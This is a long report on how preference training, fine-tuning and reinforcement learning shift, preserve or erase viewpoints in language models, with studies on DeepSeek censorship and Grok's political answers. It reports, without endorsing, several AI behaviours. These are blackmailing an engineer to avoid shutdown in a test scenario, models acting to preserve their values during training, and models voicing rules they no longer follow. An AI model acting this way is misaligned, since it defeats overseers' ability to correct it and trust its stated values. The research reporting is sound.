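| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.05 | Nearly 100% |

With a high β, the earlier stance barely changes. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to this penalty, and they found that raising β reduced the drift. But their main PPO runs used a β of 0.05, which in this example does almost nothing to preserve the earlier stance. Something else probably also limited the change. Training may have stopped long before it reached the best solution, or the reward model may have scored the stances similarly. PPO also learns only from answers the model writes, and a model that fine-tuning on WildChat has made neutral rarely writes an opposing answer for PPO to reward.

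DPO aims for the same solution. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, its loss is

−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log[π(l)/π_ref(l)]

and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Δ is the change in the log odds of w over l since training began.

SimPO has no reference. If a(w) and a(l) are the average log probabilities per token of the two answers and γ is the margin, its loss is

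−log σ(β[a(w) − a(l)] − γ)

Nothing in this formula ties the model to its earlier stance. It gives a pair more weight when the model starts out favouring the rejected answer. With the study's settings of β = 2 and γ = 0.5, if the preferred answer has an average log-probability of −1.2 per token and the rejected one −1.0, the pair's weight is σ(0.9), or 0.71. If the averages are reversed, the weight is σ(0.1), or 0.52. Yet in the experiments, SimPO hardly moved models towards opposition.

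The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, could explain this. The researchers used 0.00001 for DPO and 0.0000005 for PPO and SimPO, following common practice for each method, so DPO's steps could be about 20 times larger. Until someone repeats the comparison with matched or separately tuned learning rates, the ranking of the three methods may be due more to these settings than to the methods themselves.

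### Two problems with the explanation for DPO

Bhatia and colleagues attribute DPO's uneven results to a training signal that is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability, but the standard formula doesn't support this. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO weights each pair by σ(−βΔ), where Δ measures how much more the model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference does. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so Δ is 0 and every pair has a weight of one half, however likely the preferred answer was. The weight then falls as the model learns to favor the preferred answer, and rises above one half only if the model favors it less than the reference does.

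A simpler explanation is that, as with system prompts, equally strong training can shift a model's answers by different amounts depending on the stance it favours. Suppose the same model gives 20% supporting, 75% neutral and 5% opposing answers, and training multiplies the share of the preferred stance by 7.4, divides that of the rejected stance by 7.4, and rescales the shares to total 100%. Support rises from 20% to 66% if the labels favour it, a gain of 46 percentage points, while opposition rises from 5% to 32% if they favour that instead, a gain of 27. Actual training won't follow this arithmetic exactly, because real answers are long texts produced by the same model parameters, but this effect alone could produce the pattern in Qwen.

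The paper also states that a smaller β keeps DPO closer to the reference model, although a smaller β usually allows larger departures from it, as in the solution above. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, likewise describes β as the balance between reward and distance from the starting model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports the reciprocal of DPO's β so that a higher number means stronger pressure from the preferences.

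This is because the weight on each pair falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as βΔ rises from 0 to 2.2. With β = 1, it reaches 0.1 when the odds of the preferred answer have risen ninefold. With β = 0.1, Δ must reach 22, so training keeps raising the odds for much longer.

Bhatia and colleagues report that an experiment with different values of β confirmed their version. That is possible in a short training run, because β also multiplies the gradient, so a small β could slow the early steps. However, common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, which would cancel much of this effect. A developer who wants to protect a model's existing views should still follow the standard rule and raise β.

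### Why balanced data can leave a slant in place

DPO teaches a change relative to the reference, while SFT teaches a target. This matters to a company that wants to correct a slanted model. Suppose a model gives the Democratic answer 90% of the time, and the company trains it on data in which a share q of the examples favours that answer. If training continues to the best solution, the odds of a Democratic answer become

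SFT: q/(1 − q)

DPO: old odds × [q/(1 − q)]^(1/β)

With balanced data, q is 0.5 and q/(1 − q) is 1. SFT brings the model to 50%, but DPO leaves it at 90% because the opposing pairs cancel out. To reach 50% with DPO, the company would need 90% of the pairs to favour the Republican answer if β is 1, or about 55% if β is 0.1.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same difference. They selected 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, then trained each version again on different mixtures of answers.

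A second round of SFT brought all 11 versions to an even split when 40% to 60% of the training answers were Democratic. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they started, and the most slanted versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split.

Liu and colleagues also tested GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a question and learns from the differences in their rewards. Some slanted versions didn't reach an even split with GRPO under any mixture. They point out that when nearly all the sampled answers agree, the rewards barely differ and the model has little to learn from. The starting slant persisted most strongly when DPO came before GRPO, possibly because DPO makes a model's answers more uniform.

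SFT is a more predictable correction, but it can overshoot. On questions the training data covered, every method made models more one-sided than their data, and SFT had one of the strongest effects. The effect was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. The test used multiple-choice questions, so the results may differ for open-ended answers.

### Larger models and longer reinforcement learning

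Bhatia and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their detailed results for opposed pairs cover only the two smaller models. They trained the models briefly, without the long reinforcement learning on reasoning that many current models go through. Because they started from base models, they can't separate SFT's influence from that of values taught before it.

Evidence from much larger models comes from *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), an informal research update by Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own mix of examples. They compared the resulting models with the production versions, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

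The two versions behaved very similarly in tests covering ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmless requests, unsafe answers to harmful ones, cheating on a programming task and 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The researchers had not expected the similarity, and concluded that SFT is a good place to intervene in Gemini's behaviour. They caution that the finding may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

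None of these tests measured political stance, so the result is stronger evidence for the importance of SFT in general than for any claim about views on immigration. It also doesn't rule out an influence from reinforcement learning. If an earlier Gemini model trained with reinforcement learning wrote some of the SFT examples, those examples could pass on the effects of that training. A follow-up from the same Google DeepMind team reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. A developer who knows which stage produced a behaviour may therefore still struggle to find the examples responsible.

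Preference training can also change how a model treats different users. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested checkpoints from each training stage of several open models and measured how far their answers shifted towards an opinion the user had stated. In Olmo 3.1 (32 billion weights), this shift grew from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage. A company that uses ordinary preference data could therefore end up with a chatbot that tells liberals and conservatives different things, even if the model's average stance barely changes.

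Researchers could also use Olmo's public checkpoints to test political stance directly in a model several times larger than those in the Value Drifts study. The checkpoints include versions from before and after both DPO and reinforcement learning, so researchers could ask each version the same questions, with and without a stated opinion from the user, and see at which stage the answers change.

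## Whether later training erases an earlier viewpoint

After a model picks up a viewpoint in pretraining or midtraining, it goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and often long reinforcement learning before users see it. The company may then train the same model further for its next release. In experiments so far, values taught early usually weakened under training on other subjects, though some partly persisted. A small number of contrary examples about the same decisions could reverse these values.

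Most of these experiments concern values such as honesty or compassion for animals, because developers want to know whether safety training lasts. The best evidence about political viewpoints comes from attempts to remove the censorship in DeepSeek's models.

### Values taught from the start of pretraining

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. The comments made up about 0.55% of the training text. Another model wrote them by judging the preceding text against a constitution, a written statement of the values the researchers wanted the trained model to have. The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens.

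To separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, the researchers gave one model the comments throughout pretraining and another the same comments only in midtraining. Both then went through the same SFT. One test asked the models to pick which of four answers complied with the constitution. Another posed dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

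In the dilemmas, the model taught from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model taught only in midtraining. For smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the difference was about 4 points. However, the model taught only in midtraining resisted attempts to make it help with harmful requests at least as well as the model taught from the start.

The early values also persisted under two changes that stopped the models from refusing. Altering the chat format barely affected the models' choices in the value tests. Editing the models' internal calculations to suppress refusals made those choices worse, but the models taught the values from the start still did better than the others. Neither change involved further training, so this test resembles the one in which trained characters persisted despite instructions to stop role-playing. The results suggest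 that values and refusals depend on partly separate mechanisms, but they do not show whether either survives new training data.

To test whether later training erases an earlier viewpoint, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Scores on both value tests fell for every model, though the models taught from the start again kept their lead. Refusals weakened more, with the share of harmful requests that succeeded in one test rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data largely prevented both losses.

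The models taught from the start began ahead, so they could have lost as much as the others and still finished ahead. Their lasting lead therefore doesn't prove that the viewpoint eroded more slowly in them. The researchers had to change their scoring method for this test because the chemistry training left the models unable to answer with a single letter. They did not test reinforcement learning.

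The early values affected answers to the dilemmas only when the SFT answers had the same style and outlook as the pretraining comments. With ordinary SFT answers, most of the advantage disappeared. The researchers also removed every SFT example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model taught from the start still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while a model trained without the comments never did. A viewpoint from pretraining can therefore remain in the weights without showing in the answers, and a later change to the SFT data could bring it out.

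### Documents whose effect lasted through reinforcement learning

Teaching can also work later, at least when the following stages support it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on synthetic documents after pretraining. Some documents discussed the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, and others were stories about AIs behaving well. The researchers then tested the models in fictional scenarios, including one where a model could blackmail an engineer because it has access to company emails showing that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

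Kutasov and colleagues tested whether such gains last by putting four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. Three had been trained on the constitution documents and one had not. All four improved, and the three trained on the documents kept their advantage. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also taught, so the experiment did not show whether the values could withstand training that rewarded something else. In a separate report on automated alignment research, Anthropic states that it did not test whether the gains reported there would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

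Training directly on the desired behaviour generalised less well than training on ethical advice. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios much like the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also explained the AI's ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, reduced misbehaviour as much as the best of these sets. It also did better on a broader audit, where training directly on scenarios like the test had not reduced misbehaviour.

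A tester can easily mistake such narrow learning for the loss of a viewpoint. If a model expresses a viewpoint when answering ordinary questions but not in an unfamiliar task, later training may have removed it from that task, or the model may never have expressed it there.

### The pull back towards pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. In one of their scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suggest the model then based the story on its pretraining text, where much of the science fiction features AIs that behave badly.

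Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 era moved back towards their pretraining behaviour when fine-tuned further. Performance fell quickly at first and more slowly once the models approached that earlier behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

Their explanation treats a model as a program that compresses text. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so training on several datasets is like compressing them all with limited capacity. Let N₁ and N₂ be the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the amounts by which a little extra training worsens the model's fit to each. Ji and colleagues derive the approximate relation

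N₁ × Δ₁ ≈ N₂ × Δ₂

so the smaller dataset suffers more. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. Olmo 3 had about 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining. If the relation held exactly, further training would worsen its fit to the midtraining text 55 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

Ji and colleagues also report a *rebound*, in which more thoroughly aligned models revert faster. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that the fine-tuning examples that cause the most reversion are those whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

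The theory ignores the order of training data because it assumes that the model compresses all the datasets together. But when Minder and colleagues kept the number of comments the same and changed only when the model saw them, the results differed greatly. The rebound experiments also trained aligned models on examples of the opposite behaviour. Part of the decline may therefore come from learning those examples rather than from a special tendency to return to pretrained behaviour.

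Still, the idea implies that if a company teaches a model a view that conflicts with most of the pretraining text, later training may weaken that view even when nobody intends it to. A view that agrees with the pretraining text would not have this disadvantage.

### How 164 examples reversed 190 million tokens of midtraining

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence of fragility in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews, and wrote a charter of rules for choosing a crew. For example, a crew must have enough skill for the run, and the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year goes first. The charter never mentions cost. The rival motive was profit, which meant hiring the cheapest crew.

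The experiment had three stages:

1. The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. Another copy read about dispatchers who maximise profit.
2. They taught both copies to follow instructions, using general SFT data.
3. They fine-tuned both on 8,192 dispatching examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice.

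They then tested the copies on cases where the two motives led to different choices. The charter-trained copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning examples were consistent with both motives, so midtraining determined which one each copy usually followed.

The researchers then repeated the third stage with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter-trained copy followed the charter 13% of the time, and the profit-trained copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. The paper gives two sizes for the contrary data, 45,000 and 80,000 tokens. Even the larger is less than 0.05% of the midtraining text.

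The result is less strange because the other 8,028 examples provide no evidence about which motive to follow. Both motives predict them equally well, so all the evidence in the fine-tuning data came from the 164 contrary examples. Suppose midtraining had left odds of a million to one in favour of the charter, and each contrary example was ten times as likely to come from a dispatcher who cared about profit as from one who cared about the charter. If training worked like ideal statistical inference, six such examples would bring the odds to even.

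More midtraining didn't stop the midtrained motives from weakening. Across three models and up to a billion tokens of midtraining, the make-up of the fine-tuning data changed behaviour more than the amount of midtraining did. In another test, 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit, and both midtrained motives still weakened.

The contrary examples also made the charter-trained model sensitive to price. It had followed the charter at about the same rate however much more the charter's crew cost, but after this training it abandoned the charter more often as the extra cost grew. A test in which the charter's crew cost only slightly more could have missed much of the change.

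Models also often broke rules that appeared only in midtraining. Fine-tuning covered five of the charter's seven clauses. After fine-tuning in which every example followed the charter, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of those two clauses in the midtraining documents with general descriptions.

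This seems to conflict with the finding that answers about economics shift a model's views on prisons and schools. A likely reason is that real political opinions already appear together in pretraining text, while the clauses of an invented charter do not. A viewpoint that belongs to a familiar ideology may therefore spread to new subjects and persist on them better than an arbitrary list of positions.

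Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, in artificial settings, and note that AI companies may have better methods. They cite Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later training for reasoning. They also cite Cho and colleagues, who found benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when the model faced pressure or conflict.

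### Models that endorse rules they no longer follow

In conversation, the charter-trained model seemed unaffected by the contrary examples. Its answers still showed knowledge of the clauses and expressed a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, even though it now usually chose the cheapest crew. A tester who asked only for its opinions would have concluded that midtraining had worked.

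Reinforcement learning opened a similar gap. Baines and colleagues used a Gemma 4 model and, as before, tasks on which both motives led to the same choice. After SFT, the charter-trained model had a 34% advantage over a control in following the charter. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the advantage was only 8%, and both models preferred the cheapest crew. A version of the charter-trained model that reasoned first often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in midtraining, but then chose the cheapest one. It may have forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

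Kutasov and colleagues found closer agreement between what models say and what they do. Their experimental models that recalled the constitution better also answered open questions more in line with it and blackmailed less often. These models differed mainly in the documents they had read, and none had trained on examples that contradicted those documents. Recall may predict behaviour fairly well until a model trains on such examples. Even so, their models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

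For a political viewpoint, the equivalent of choosing a crew might be selecting news stories for a summary or deciding which of two applicants deserves a grant. After a correction, a chatbot could state balanced opinions on immigration but still favour one side in these tasks. It could also keep stating a slanted opinion that no longer affects how it does them.

### Helpfulness training and coding training

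Later training can also weaken a value without contradicting it. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B midtrained on 3,000 synthetic documents to show compassion for animals. They trained copies on either coding tasks or general helpfulness tasks, such as summarizing, brainstorming and answering factual questions. A judge model scored the copies' answers to 30 English questions.

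| Training after midtraining | Examples | Compassion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.2% |
| Helpfulness, SFT | 5,000 | 35.7% |
| Coding, SFT | 5,000 | 65.2% |
| Helpfulness, reinforcement learning | 1,500 | 15.4% |
| Coding, reinforcement learning | 1,500 | 30.3% |

The rise after coding SFT is not statistically significant, and the other three scores are significantly below the starting point. In one example, a landowner asked how to manage hundreds of wild horses. The model with helpfulness SFT recommended culling and fencing, with a budget. The model with coding SFT also listed culling first, but it discussed humane methods, fertility control and rehoming.

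Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness examples interfere with the value because they teach a model how to give advice, while coding examples concern something else. They did not check this by examining the models' internal calculations. Another possible explanation is that the helpfulness data was poor. After SFT on it, the model's score on control questions about things that cannot feel also fell, from 56% to 22%, which suggests that its answers got worse in general. Training on a third subject, such as mathematics, would have helped show whether coding examples interfere unusually little or helpfulness examples unusually much.

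The reinforcement learning comparison is weaker because the two copies had different reward models as well as different examples. A second test, of general moral reasoning, gave inconsistent results. The paper reports a gap of 25.5 points between the SFT models on 67 English questions in one evaluation, but only 2.8 points on the English part of another. The compassion result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, one judge and few questions, so it needs repeating before a developer relies on it.

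An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), shows that an advantage can disappear quickly. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about animal welfare and another on compassionate questions and answers. They then trained both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
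|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the initial gap doesn't show that documents are a better format. In the right-hand column, instructions unrelated to animals raised the score by 11 points, so the test probably measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion. The same paper reports that an untrained base model scored 10.2% before generic SFT and 17% to 20% after it. Seawell and colleagues used a different version of the test, but their 35.7% may also reflect some surviving compassion.

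The evidence on reinforcement learning conflicts as well. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that SFT greatly reduced compassion and reinforcement learning did not, whereas Seawell and colleagues saw larger losses after reinforcement learning than after SFT. Both studies used an OpenAssistant reward model to score helpfulness, so the reward alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Why some values last and others don't

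Much of the disagreement arises because the later examples teach different things about the same decisions. Chemistry problems do not teach a model to hide fabricated trial results, so training on them weakened the values in Minder and colleagues' experiment without reversing them. The reinforcement learning in *Teaching Claude Why* rewarded the taught behaviour and strengthened it. The 164 contrary examples showed a different choice in exactly the situation the test used. Preference training likewise changes a stance most when the preferred and rejected answers disagree.

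By this account, later training on general chat data such as WildChat is more likely to erase an earlier viewpoint than training on chemistry or code, because chat data includes requests for advice and opinions.

How thoroughly the viewpoint was first taught probably matters too. Minder and colleagues' comments were spread through hundreds of billions of tokens, while Brazilek and Tidmarsh added a few thousand documents to a model already trained to follow instructions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that adding the documents after instruction training may explain why their effect faded, when Tice and colleagues, who trained from base models, reported a more durable one. Some models may also act to preserve their values during training, as in a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues that Seawell and colleagues cite.

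No experiment has yet varied both when a viewpoint is taught and what the later training contains. Minder and colleagues have released their models, so researchers could fine-tune the early-taught and late-taught versions on the same small set of contrary examples. If the viewpoint reversed equally fast in both, early teaching would offer little protection against deliberate correction.

### Training methods that limit drift

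A developer can also choose a training method that keeps the model closer to its starting point. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods on the same subjects, including school mathematics, in open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. It measured side effects with questions about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

With small amounts of training, the methods hardly differed. Between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, models trained with SFT began to agree more with statements typical of these traits, even though they had trained only on ordinary problems. DPO also caused a clear drift. Two other methods caused virtually none:

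- KL-regularised fine-tuning combines the ordinary training loss with a KL penalty like PPO's.
- ORPO combines SFT with a comparison between a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. Its loss is the SFT loss − λ log σ(log π(w) − log π(l)), where λ sets the weight of the comparison.

The KL penalty should have this effect, but ORPO's stability is harder to explain. Unlike plain SFT, ORPO trained on rejected answers that included unsafe ones, but DPO did too and still drifted. The paper's formula for DPO leaves out the reference model, which normally keeps the trained model close to its starting point. If the experiments followed that formula, the result may not apply to standard DPO.

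After 800,000 tokens, the more stable ORPO version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while a version trained with *inoculation prompting* solved 73.5%. In inoculation prompting, some prompts openly request unwanted behaviour so that the model links that behaviour to the request. The personality answers of the version trained this way drifted about as much as under SFT.

Vennemeyer and colleagues measured questionnaire answers, not political views or actions, and trained small add-ons instead of all the model's weights. If the results carry over, the penalty that protects a company's safety training would also protect a viewpoint someone had put into the model earlier.

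### Removing DeepSeek's censorship

DeepSeek-R1 is a real case of deliberate removal. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three models from OpenAI and Meta answered. For 97.3% of the prompts, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China, and it refused the rest.

The AI search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts in several languages, covering about 300 censored topics, and called the result R1-1776. When Naseh and colleagues gave it the 10,030 prompts, it censored none of them. But the new answers weren't always correct. A judge model flagged one for wrongly describing the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

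Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) then found, in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, that compression could bring the censorship back. They tested a version of R1-1776 with 70 billion weights, first with each weight stored in 16 bits and then with each rounded to 8 bits to save memory. The 8-bit version refused questions on ten groups of topics that the 16-bit version answered. When asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version declined to answer, while the 16-bit version described the protests and the crackdown.

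Perplexity evaluated the full version during development, but its public API ran the compressed one, as one of its engineers confirmed to the researchers. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

Rounding may have undone some of the small changes that retraining made. Suppose the 8-bit format can store only multiples of 0.01, and retraining moved a weight from 0.231 to 0.234. Both values round to 0.23, so the compressed model loses the change. If this happened to enough of the weights involved, the older refusals could return. The case shows that an apparently neutral technical step can still restore the earlier behaviour after retraining. Testers therefore need to examine the exact version that users receive.

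### Censorship that mostly failed to transfer

DeepSeek also made six smaller models by *distillation*, in this case fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts. Most of those cases concerned Tiananmen Square.

This is probably because the distillation data contained few censored answers. To test how many would make a model censor its own answers, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples and added some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of them, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With ten, the rate was 82%, and with ten identical refusals it was 98.5%. Scores on mathematics and science tests didn't consistently fall.

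The censorship also spread to other sensitive Chinese subjects. On unrelated science questions, the model more often answered without reasoning first, as R1 does when it censors. Unusually brief or missing reasoning could therefore be a side effect worth checking for, although it has many causes unrelated to censorship.

The rates for DeepSeek's own distilled models may understate how much those models censor. Rager and colleagues found that the 70-billion-weight model refused a wide range of subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, including human rights and Taiwan. Naseh and colleagues defined refusal differently and used different prompts, all of which the original R1 had censored. A distilled model can refuse different subjects than its teacher does, so testers should also write questions specifically for it.

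### What survived in each experiment

| Study | Where the model learned the value | What followed | What survived | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Throughout pretraining | SFT, then 60,000 chemistry examples | Weaker values, with a continued lead over late-taught models | Choices between listed options |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents after pretraining | SFT, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | The advantage from the documents | Words and simulated actions |
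| Ji and colleagues | Alignment training | Further fine-tuning | Little, as behaviour moved back towards pretraining | Words |
| Baines and colleagues | Midtraining | 8,192 examples, 2% of them contrary | Stated support for the charter; rule-following fell from 90% to 13% | Words and choices |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Documents added to a finished assistant | 5,000 unrelated instructions | No clear advantage over question-and-answer training | Words |
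| Seawell and colleagues | Midtraining | 5,000 helpfulness examples | A score of 35.7%, down from 60.2% | Words |
| Seawell and colleagues | Midtraining | 5,000 coding examples | A score of 65.2%, not significantly changed | Words |
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | The original assistant's training | Up to 800,000 tokens of mathematics | Personality answers under ORPO and the KL penalty, but not under SFT | Words |
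| Naseh and colleagues | DeepSeek's training of R1 | Perplexity's retraining on 40,000 prompts | No censorship on 10,030 prompts | Words |
| Rager and colleagues | DeepSeek's training of R1 | Perplexity's retraining, then compression to 8 bits | Refusals on ten groups of topics | Words |

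## Judging whether a viewpoint was imposed on purpose

A tester can prove that a chatbot's answers on immigration have shifted without knowing who caused the shift or why. Outsiders rarely see the decision, so they have to infer it from the change's pattern and timing and any records the company releases.

Showing that a viewpoint was imposed on purpose requires evidence that someone meant the chatbot to express that viewpoint, not just that someone made a deliberate edit. In July 2025, someone at xAI deliberately told Grok to assume that the media are biased, but probably nobody there wanted it to praise Hitler.

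### The order of comparisons

1. Put the same questions to the consumer product and the API. If only the product has shifted, the cause is probably its system prompt, filters, search tool or choice of model. If both have shifted, training is more likely.
2. Repeat the questions with search on and off to see whether the queries or pages caused the slant.
3. Compare the old release with the new one, using archived answers if the company has withdrawn the old model. A new release changes many things at once, so a shift that began with one is more likely to be a side effect.
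4. Ask about unrelated subjects, and include non-political questions in the same form. These show whether the change is confined to one viewpoint or affects the chatbot's answers in general.
5. Compare the date of the shift with published prompts, release notes and public statements by the company and its owner.
6. Ask the company for documents. The most useful are the prompt's edit history, with the names of those who made and approved each edit, the briefs for training examples, and the guidelines for raters.

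Public statements come late in this order because they can bias the tester. A tester who starts with an owner's complaint will tend to ask only about the subject of that complaint, and to assume that any change they find was deliberate.

Document requests come last because the earlier steps make them specific. A company can more easily give a general denial to a broad question about political bias than to a request for every edit to the app's system prompt between two dates.

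### A change that appeared only on Grok's website

The July 2026 study *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* shows how much researchers can learn from these comparisons without documents. The researchers asked versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate a statement's scientific reliability from 0 to 100. The statement begins with accepted ideas about kin selection and ends by claiming that migration erodes a population's genetic continuity. It follows the arguments of Frank Salter, whose ethnonationalist theory mainstream evolutionary biologists reject. The researchers became curious after Grok cited Salter in a conversation on X about a European student exchange programme.

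The researchers ran each API test 20 to 30 times at a temperature of 0. On the websites, they typed the prompt by hand into new chats from two accounts per model.

| Dates | Grok version | Website score | API score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October to 3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | Average 33.2, range 10 to 92 | Average 24.8 |
| 8 to 11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | Average 71.0, range 70 to 75 | Average 24.8 |
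| 23 to 24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Average 71.7 | Average 74.8 |
| 14 to 15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Average 5.5, range 0 to 42 | Average 75.0 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the jump came from the product and not from the weights behind the API. The difference in temperature may explain some of the website's wide spread in the first round, but not the rise in its average.

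The timing suggests that the system prompt was the cause. On 7 November, between the first two rounds, Elon Musk reposted a message that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. xAI published no documentation of the change.

The website may instead have switched to a different model. In late November, Grok 4 Fast scored exactly 70 in all 20 of its API runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored between 70 and 75. The website's scores after its change were almost the same. If the site had started sending requests to a Fast model, its scores would have jumped and steadied without any edit to the prompt. The researchers mention routing between models as a possible influence, but they treat the website's Grok 4 as the same model in both rounds. Running the Fast model through the API during the first two rounds, and adding the website's published prompt to Grok 4, would have helped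 separate the two explanations.

Even if a prompt update caused the jump, its author may not have been thinking about ethnonationalism. An instruction to hedge less, or to defer less to mainstream opinion, might have had the same effect. The study's control questions don't rule this out. Every model gave an average rating of 95 or above to a standard account of natural selection, and 5 or below to a claim that children inherit their parents' exercised muscles, so Grok could still tell clear truths from clear falsehoods. But it may have started giving higher ratings to any statement that adds an unsupported conclusion to sound premises. A control statement of that kind about diet or astronomy would have tested this. If only the ethnonationalist statement's rating had risen, the case for a deliberate change would be stronger.

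The February results make it harder to see a lasting purpose. On the website, the model answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs and 40 or 42 in the other two, while through the API it still answered about 75. In one run it wrote 40 and then added a 0. The researchers interpret the zeros as a malfunction, because the versions that reason before answering gave moderate scores on the same website and never a 0. xAI could also have added a filter or an instruction to suppress such answers.

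Differences between website and API are also common at other companies, so they are weak evidence of intent. GPT-4.1 averaged 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website in early November, while Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the website in February. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all 15 website runs but scored it 25 every time through the API.

### Rival explanations

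Four other explanations can produce a shift that looks like an imposed viewpoint.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The shift disappears with new questions and fresh answers | The shift recurs at about the same size |
| A change in how the chatbot adapts to users | Answers change only for users who reveal their politics | Answers also change for users who reveal nothing |
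| A side effect of narrow training data | Views move on subjects that nobody had a reason to target, and the data had another purpose | The brief for the data describes the view |
| An employee acting alone | The edit history shows no approval, and the company reverses the edit once it learns of it | A manager approved the edit, or the company keeps it |

Chance is the easiest to rule out, since a permutation test on fresh answers does most of the work.

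Averaging can mask a change in accommodation, as it did between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. Accommodation can also look like a shift in the chatbot's own views if the tester's account has a memory of earlier conversations. To check for both problems, the tester can repeat the test with a new account, then with scripted conservative and liberal users. If the chatbot has started to agree with conservatives but not with liberals, accommodation doesn't fully explain the change, and the tester still has to explain why the chatbot accommodates only one side.

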